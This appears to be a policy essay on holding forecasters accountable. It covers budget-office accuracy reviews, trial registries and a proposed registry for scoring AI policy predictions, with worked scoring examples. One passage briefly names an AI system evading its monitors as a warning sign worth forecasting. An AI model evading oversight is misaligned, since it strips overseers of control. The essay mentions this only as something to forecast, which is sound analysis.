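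Regular scoring can also show where errors come from. In an earlier evaluation, CBO found that its six-year spending projections were wrong largely because it expected interest rates to be higher than they turned out to be. Leaving out interest payments cut the average error by more than half. CBO (2025) also compares its economic forecasts with those of the administration and private forecasters, which helps readers tell whether a forecast missed because the year was hard to predict or because the forecaster did poorly.

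Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the government's official forecasts and must by law assess their accuracy at least once a year. According to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the OBR expected in March 2024 that the government would borrow £87 billion in the next financial year, but the government borrowed £152 billion. Part of the gap arose because ministers later decided to spend more, which the OBR could not include because it has to base its forecasts on stated policy. But the OBR also underestimated inflation, interest rates and some kinds of spending.

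The OBR lists the changes it has made because of past errors. After the 2022 energy crisis, it underestimated how far higher energy prices would feed through into wages and other prices, so it changed that assumption and some of its inflation equations. It also expected higher interest rates to raise revenue from tax on savings faster than they did, so its model now gives some weight to the previous year's rate. In November 2025 it lowered its forecasts of revenue from alcohol and tobacco taxes, which had been too high.

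These fixes are sensible, but they don't prove that the OBR's forecasts have become more accurate. A war or pandemic can cause much larger errors than a better savings model would remove. Nobody can observe how accurate the forecasts would have been without the OBR's annual reviews.

### What technology policy lacks

Budget offices and forecasting tournaments have several advantages that advisers on technology usually don't.

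| | Budget offices | Good Judgment Project | Technology policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Much the same questions every year | Over 80 questions a year | Often one forecast per law |
| Time to an answer | Often one to five years | 102 days on average | Often many years |
| Who settles the question | Official accounts | Organisers, using fixed rules | Often nobody |

Governments could fix some of this by collecting data, as Australia did for its social media law, but they can't make a ten-year effect appear sooner. An adviser who forecasts what an AI law will do by 2036 will learn of any mistake too late to apply the lesson to the next few laws.

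No one knows whether keeping score improves forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead. Questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for at most 418 days, and the researchers who compared accountability for results with accountability for reasoning thought their findings were most relevant to forecasts of 12 to 24 months. Scoring the same people on short-range questions instead may not help much, since short-run accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on ways to reward honest long-range forecasts.

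### Do people choose advisers with good records?

Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy improves predictions on short-range political questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports growing evidence that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. Giving those people more weight in an average also makes the average more accurate.

It takes many forecasts to separate skill from luck. In the accountability experiment, the results group beat the reasoning group by 0.05 over 135 questions, which is very unlikely to be chance. If there had been only 20 questions, with the same gap and the same spread in scores, chance would be a plausible explanation. These scores were also averages of large groups, and individuals' scores vary more. Few witnesses will ever give a committee 20 forecasts it can check.

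People also don't always check an adviser's record. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun ran experiments in which participants took advice from advisers who differed in confidence and accuracy. When participants could easily see how accurate the advisers had been, they distrusted those who were confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying the records of confident advisers.

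Attempts to publish such records haven't lasted. PunditTracker, a website that graded political, financial and sports commentators in the early 2010s, stopped after a few years. The research firm CXO Advisory graded more than 6,500 stock-market forecasts by 68 experts, found that about 47 percent were right, and then ended the project. These projects may have ended because grading was slow and earned little, which language models could change. But there is little sign that anyone lost an audience because of low grades.

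Organisations can suffer for publishing their own errors, a problem that advisers who have never published a record don't have. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) cites CBO's average revenue error of 6 percent and claims that CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue. But that average doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and CBO has made both about equally often. GB News put the OBR's "blunder" in its headline about the 2026 evaluation (Sledge, 2026), although part of the error came from ministers' later decisions.

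### Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

Leicht argues in *Powerless Predictions* that forecasts about AI have done very little to change the strategy of groups trying to influence AI policy, even though the forecasters are often "directionally right". In Leicht's view, campaigners for AI safety in 2023 and 2024 planned for the politics of the time. They did not foresee that AI's economic importance would weaken governments' interest in safety, or that their ties to one political side would make their gains easy to reverse. They also supported rules based on the computing power used to train a model, which became a less precise measure of risk. Leicht thinks this contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

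Leicht proposes that each policy organisation bet on one specific prediction. A group that expects AI to take jobs first, for example, would ally with unions and prepare proposals for that moment. Many groups would fail, but whichever guessed right would be ready when politicians wanted answers.

The claim about weak influence is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Leicht doesn't score any forecasts, and campaigners can lose to richer opponents even if they use good forecasts well. Most of the missed developments were political rather than technical. The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story held up better than its political ones, so campaigners may not have had good political forecasts to use. If an organisation staked its future on one prediction, its staff would also have a strong reason to explain away evidence against it.

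Some organisations use forecasts. Staff at Open Philanthropy predict the results of grants and later check those predictions to get better at forecasting. British officials have made forecasts on an internal government platform called Cosmic Bazaar since 2020. Policy documents from the British and Dutch governments have cited work by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. But a citation doesn't show that the work changed a decision, and no public study appears to show that scored forecasts have improved Open Philanthropy's grants or British policies.

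CBO probably has more influence than any of these forecasters. Congress generally uses CBO's projections, adjusted for new laws, to enforce budget rules when considering legislation. That influence comes from CBO's place in the budget process, so CBO would keep it even after a year of inaccurate projections.

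## How would a prediction registry for AI policy advice work?

A prediction registry is a public, time-stamped record of forecasts that can't be altered and are scored later. No legislature appears to run one for advice about technology. But medical researchers have publicly registered their trials since 2000, and several websites collect and score forecasts, so most of the components already exist and their weaknesses are well known.

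### Lessons from medical trials

Before registries, researchers testing a drug could measure a dozen outcomes and then present the most favorable one as the study's main outcome. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American government website, asks them to name their main outcome in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a benefit on the main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later did, and researchers had registered all 25 before publishing.

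Good heart drugs may have become harder to find, but in 12 of the 25 later trials the researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, they could have presented nearly half of these trials as successes, which isn't far below the earlier rate. Advisers who never write down exactly what they predict can likewise pick a flattering measure afterwards.

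Journals did a lot to make clinical trial registration normal. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* reports that since 2005 an international group of medical journals has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish it. A 2007 US law then required registration for many trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that researchers now have 21 days after the first patient joins to register, and a year after the main data collection ends to post results.

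Compliance has been excellent for trials that regulators were going to examine anyway. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found that, among trials supporting approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs, the share with posted results rose from 10 percent before the law to 100 percent after it. Compliance is much worse elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American medicines, estimates that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law have no posted results, and says it has emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers to remind them (FDA, 2026).

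TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent estimate of 21.5 percent. The two figures differ partly because officials have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it. By May 2026 the FDA had sent eight warning letters and fined nobody. It sent letters to two more companies in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

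Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the registered plan with the published result. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading journals. In 58, the trial's researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58. The journals published 23, and two of the five rejected every letter. Checking took between one and seven hours per trial, so a policy registry would need a budget for this work as well as for the website.

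### Registries and near-registries for forecasts

Researchers use the Social Science Prediction Platform, which economists launched in 2020, to describe a study and ask people to predict its results before anyone knows them. Many of the studies are randomised experiments, so forecasters are predicting a programme's effects, which legislators want to know. But this only works if somebody runs an experiment, and nobody does that for most laws.

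Metaculus and Good Judgment Open let anyone forecast public events and then publish the scores. Participants pick their own questions, many use pseudonyms, and few have advised a government about the events they forecast. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a yearly survey run by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo leads. Everyone gets the same questions, but all of them are optional. The combined forecast for 2025 was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care.

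Another approach is to collect forecasts people have already made. The website *AI Prophecy Index* (2025) tracks public forecasts by named people, including 22 from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. This approach doesn't require anyone to volunteer, but whoever keeps the list decides which remarks count as forecasts.

The Swift Centre, a British forecasting group, came closest to testing forecasts in policy advice. In February 2026 it launched a competition in which people wrote short briefs for a political leader, based on the centre's own forecasts for five AI scenarios. Judges with experience in fields such as defence and energy graded the 29 entries on the quality of the advice, not its later accuracy, and no comparison group wrote briefs without forecasts. A second competition could ask entrants to predict what their recommendations would achieve, and a registry could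 start with those predictions.

Recent proposals for AI governance have mostly been about research rather than advice. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI researchers to register their hypotheses before running experiments, so that policymakers can tell solid findings from flukes. In a small example in *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) registered a prediction that 60 to 90 percent of the duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act would be ones a chatbot could itself obey or break in a single response. They reported that the prediction was wrong. The figure was 39.3 percent, and most of the duties fell on companies.

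### A sample entry

Suppose a lobbyist tells a committee in New York in January 2027 that the state's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, "will never be enforced". The act takes effect that month. It makes the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The lobbyist's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
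|---|---|
| Claim as spoken | "This law will never be enforced." |
| Registered forecast | By 31 December 2028, New York's attorney general will sue a developer under the RAISE Act, or announce a settlement under it that includes a payment. |
| Probability | 20% |
| Filing date | 15 January 2027 |
| Data source | Court records and the attorney general's press releases |
| Special cases | Lawsuits under other laws don't count. The entry is void if Congress or a court blocks the act before 2028. |
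| Adjudicator | A named law professor, with appeals to a panel of three |
| Author's interests | Works for a trade association that gets a quarter of its income from two developers covered by the act |
| Baselines on the filing date | AI system 35%, median of other advisers 30% |

It would then go through these steps:

1. Registry staff check the wording. If the lobbyist's draft only said "enforced", they would ask whether a warning letter counts.
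2. They publish the entry with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing even a comma would give a different code, so anyone can check that the entry is the original.
3. The lobbyist can add new forecasts later, but the score uses the one that stood when legislators voted. Otherwise the lobbyist could say 20 percent at the hearing and 95 percent once a lawsuit looked certain.
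4. In January 2029 the professor checks the sources, working from a copy without the probabilities, and publishes a decision with reasons. Anyone can appeal within 30 days.
5. The registry calculates the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if the state acts | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| AI system | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Median of other advisers | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

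A single entry is weak evidence of anyone's skill. But some of the benefit is immediate, because registering a prediction can show the committee that a lobbyist who said "never" meant "probably not".

### Advisers who file only safe claims

An adviser who can choose which predictions to file will be tempted to file ones that are almost certain to come true. Two advisers could both be perfectly calibrated even if one files only predictions like "Congress will not ban AI this year" at 98 percent, and the other files predictions at 80 percent on hard questions where an uninformed person would say 50 percent.

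| | Adviser with safe claims | Adviser with hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 98% | 80% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Baseline forecast | 98% | 50% |
| Baseline's expected score | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Improvement on the baseline | 0 | 0.09 |

On raw scores the first adviser looks eight times better, even though anyone could have made the same forecasts. Subtracting the baseline's score corrects this, as long as someone records a good baseline for every entry.

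Compulsory questions are a stronger remedy. Karger and colleagues require every AI system in ForecastBench to answer every question. If a system skips one, they fill the gap with 50 percent or, for questions taken from forecasting sites, with the crowd's forecast. In a registry, advisers who received the crowd's forecast for skipped questions could skip the hard ones without hurting their score. Filling the gap with 50 percent gives them a reason to answer, because it is a poor forecast for most events. A committee could set five questions for everyone who testifies on a bill and compare the witnesses only on those.

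Shared questions give power to whoever writes them. A chair who opposes a bill could ask about lawsuits and compliance costs but not about accidents. Each party could write half the questions, or staff could draw them at random from a longer list. Shared questions also overlap. If five questions all depend on whether a court suspends the law, a witness who mispredicts the ruling will miss all five. Metaculus gives some of its tournament questions less weight for this reason.

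### The trouble with "if the law passes"

Most policy advice is conditional, and even honest conditional forecasts can mislead people about whether a policy helps or harms. Suppose 1,000 legislatures are deciding whether to pass an AI safety law. AI incidents are rising in 400 of their jurisdictions, and 80 percent of those legislatures pass the law. Incidents are steady in the other 600, where 20 percent pass it. Suppose also that the law halves the risk of a serious incident in the following year, from 60 to 30 percent where incidents are rising and from 10 to 5 percent where they are steady.

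| Places with a serious incident | Law passed | Law failed |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents already rising | 96 of 320 (30%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Incidents steady | 6 of 120 (5%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| All places | 102 of 440 (23%) | 96 of 560 (17%) |

The law halves the risk of serious incidents everywhere, but they are still more common in the places that passed it because those places had a higher risk to begin with. To get the best expected score, a forecaster who doesn't know whether incidents are rising should answer 23 percent if the law passes and 17 percent if it fails. A legislator who mistook that difference for the law's effect would vote against the law even though it reduces the risk.

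Asking forecasters the day before the vote helps, because by then everyone can see whether incidents are rising. Forecasters can then answer for places like their own, and either of the first two rows gives the right comparison. The registry could also ask for separate forecasts for each situation. But the problem returns if legislators act on something the forecasters don't know, such as a secret briefing.

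If a law passes, nobody can score what an adviser said would happen without it, which also weakens the incentive to be accurate. An opponent of a bill that is sure to pass can claim, at no risk to their record, that incidents would be almost impossible if the bill failed.

Random assignment deals with both difficulties. If a regulator can inspect only half of the companies covered by a law in its first year, it could choose them at random, and advisers could forecast the results for each half. The registry could then score both forecasts, and the difference in results between the two groups would be a fair estimate of the inspections' effect. Laws on the most advanced AI cover only a few developers, so the groups would be tiny. Random assignment is better suited to rules for the thousands of schools, hospitals and employers that use AI.

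Staggered adoption, where places introduce a law at different times, provides a comparison group without random assignment. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, a year before those of New York and Illinois. But developers sell much the same models in every state, so a precaution they take for California probably protects New Yorkers too. Studies of the GDPR had the same problem with American companies. States that act early may also differ from the others in ways that affect the outcome.

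### Slow outcomes

An adviser who predicts in 2027 what a law will do by 2037 may have retired before anyone checks. Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so that some scores arrive early. A policy adviser could similarly make a chain of interim forecasts. For an audit law, the adviser might predict that auditors will find serious faults at some developers by 2029, that the developers will fix most of them within a year, and that incidents will fall by 2033. If the auditors find nothing, there is already a reason to doubt the forecast about incidents.

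Early steps can also succeed while the final one fails. Platforms in Australia removed millions of children's accounts, but most of the children kept using the platforms.

Karger and colleagues score forecasts on questions still open on forecasting sites against the crowd's latest forecast, because crowds tend to move towards the right answer as the resolution date approaches. A registry could also ask advisers to predict what a panel of experts will conclude in 2032, which would let it include questions with no clean data, such as whether a law was worth its cost. It could draw the panel by lot from a list that both sides accept. Both methods, though, reward people for predicting opinion. An adviser who thinks a risk is 40 percent, but expects the panel to say 5 percent, would expect to score best by answering 5 percent. The registry should therefore label these scores as provisional and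 replace them once there is a real outcome.

### Rare disasters

Years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence about who had judged the risk correctly, as with the early warnings about recombinant DNA. Even if a catastrophe happened, an adviser who had put the yearly chance at 1 percent would get a Brier score of 0.98, hardly different from the 0.998 for one who had said 0.1 percent. A logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, separates them much better, at −4.6 and −6.9 (higher is better). It also rewards honest probabilities, so a registry should use it for rare events, although the registry would still have to wait just as long for evidence.

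A registry is more useful for forecasts of events that would probably come before a disaster, such as the theft of a dangerous model or an AI system evading its monitors outside a test. Some of these events may happen often enough for the registry to score the forecasts. People would still have to judge how much a near miss should raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

### Disputes and gaming

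Even Metaculus, which writes forecasting questions professionally, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament for AI systems in early 2026. Questions about AI laws will probably be annulled at least as often, because legislators amend bills and agencies change what they count.

Voiding questions biases an adviser's record if advisers request it mainly for forecasts they got wrong. An adviser who misses four of 20 forecasts has a miss rate of 20 percent. If two of those misses are voided, the rate falls to 2 in 18, or 11 percent. The registry should keep voided entries public, with the reason and the name of whoever objected.

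Interested parties can also influence the outcome. A developer could predict few safety incidents and then leave some unreported. Scoring can't prevent this, so the adjudicator needs a source that the forecaster doesn't control. Some advisers won't care about their scores. A lobbyist, for example, may accept a bad score in three years in return for defeating a bill this year. If forecasters declare their interests, then after a few hundred entries the registry could show whether people paid by developers were less accurate about compliance costs than people who weren't.

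Others will exploit the scoring formula. Some of Metaculus's bot makers noticed that the site scored certain questions as if fractional answers were possible, even though the answers had to be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. By putting all their probability on whole numbers, they raised their scores without forecasting any better. People entering forecasts by hand couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus corrected the questions when it found out. It also hid its professional forecasters' answers from the bots to prevent copying. A policy registry could keep forecasts secret until the filing deadline, then publish them all together before the vote.

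### AI forecasts as a baseline

Every entry needs a baseline, and AI forecasts are a cheaper way to get one than panels of skilled people. The best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question.

They are also accurate. In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, a team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Metaculus calculates these points from the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. In 2025 the bots gave roughly 18 percent less probability than the professionals to what then happened, and in 2026 they gave about 1 percent less. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

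Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes such comparisons. It says that superforecasters still led that test in early 2026, and warns that an AI win there would mean less than it seems, because the human forecasts date from 2024 and answered different questions. Many of the questions are also about things like weather and share prices, where access to data helps more than judgment. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but these objections are reasonable. But AI companies have released stronger models since early 2026, so advisers should expect the baseline to be hard to beat.

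If a witness's predictions are no more accurate than an AI forecast that costs a dollar or two, legislators should give the witness's numbers less weight, though the witness's explanation may still be worth hearing. The registry has to store the AI forecast on the filing date, because a later model may have been trained on data that includes the outcome. It should use models from several companies, since each developer has an interest in what legislators believe about AI laws. The tournament questions were all resolved within about five months, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI systems forecast ten years ahead.

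### What the state AI laws will supply

Until recently, a registry would have had few official figures on AI safety to use. Three state laws will supply some.

| State | What the law produces | A forecast it could settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports within 15 days, and from 2027 yearly totals without company names | How many incidents developers will report | Outsiders can't match the totals to companies |
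| New York | Incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, and penalties | Whether the state will penalise anyone | There may be very few cases |
| Illinois | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Whether auditors will report serious failures | Much depends on how much of each audit becomes public |

The incident counts will be hard to interpret. If developers report 10 incidents in 2027 and 30 in 2028, the increase may be because AI became more dangerous or because developers became more honest. A registry could also track the share of known incidents that journalists or researchers revealed before the developer reported them. If that share fell while the total rose, better reporting would be the more likely explanation.

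California, New York and Illinois also set different deadlines, so anyone adding up their totals should first check for double counting and differences in definition. The laws mainly cover severe risks from the largest developers and won't show how AI affects jobs or what compliance costs. A legislature that wants to test forecasts about jobs or compliance costs will have to collect that data separately.

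### Who could run it

| Host | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can set conditions for witnesses | The majority party could choose slanted questions or bury bad results |
| Audit office | Knows how to examine official records | Depends on the legislature for its budget |
| University | Usually has no direct stake in the law | Can't make anyone file, and grants run out |
| Private platform | Already has software and forecasters | May close, or sell services to the people it scores |

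Dividing the work would avoid most of these weaknesses. A committee could decline to print a written statement until its author had answered the shared questions, much as journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Experience with medical trials suggests that this would work better than fines that nobody imposes. A private platform could run the website, and the audit office could decide the outcomes. If COMPare's pace is a guide, checking 1,000 entries a year would take at most about four people.

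A university could keep a copy of everything and check the results, as the University of Oxford already does for medicine. *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a regularly updated website from Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists overdue trials because the American regulator doesn't track compliance publicly. This is possible only because the registry's data are open to everyone.

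### Review clauses, adversarial collaboration and markets

A legislature could instead write a review clause into each AI law. Reviewers can demand documents that no registry could get, but governments often skip or delay reviews, and the reviewers rarely look at the original forecasts. If the clause required reviewers to settle listed registry entries, they would have specific predictions to test, and the registry would have an official adjudicator.

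In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand what would count against each of them, so they have less room to dispute the outcome. Barbara Mellers has proposed one to critics of the Good Judgment Project's results. The method suits a few large disagreements, but it takes a lot of work and needs opponents who want to find out who is right, and many lobbyists don't.

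Prediction markets are the oldest of these ideas in regulation. In *An Analysis of the Ninth Government Report on the Costs and Benefits*, Hahn and Litan (2006) urged the White House budget office to help agencies use "information markets", where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. One of their examples was a contract on how an air-quality rule would affect lung cancer 20 years later. They expected well-designed markets to beat most other forecasts, but wanted them only to supplement ordinary analysis. They saw state gambling law as the main obstacle. Gambling law has become less of a barrier since federal regulators approved an exchange called Kalshi in 2020, although several states have challenged its sports contracts.

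Traders lose money when they are wrong, which is a stronger incentive to be accurate than a bad score. But long delays distort prices. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening in 20 years and traders could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a contract paying $1 is worth only about 23 cents today (0.60/1.05²⁰). Unless the exchange paid interest on the traders' money, a legislator who read the price as a probability would think the event had only a 23 percent chance of happening.

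Prediction markets, like other forecasts, can mislead when they are conditional on a law passing. Agencies tend to regulate where pollution is worst, so a contract on cancer rates under a strict rule could make a good rule look harmful. An employee who knew about an unreported AI accident could also profit by betting on it or by delaying the report.

A market also doesn't make any particular adviser answerable, because its price comes from many traders, most of whom never advised the government. Few people are likely to trade on how many audits Illinois developers will fail. If a question does attract enough traders, the registry could record the market price on the filing date as another baseline, next to the AI forecast.
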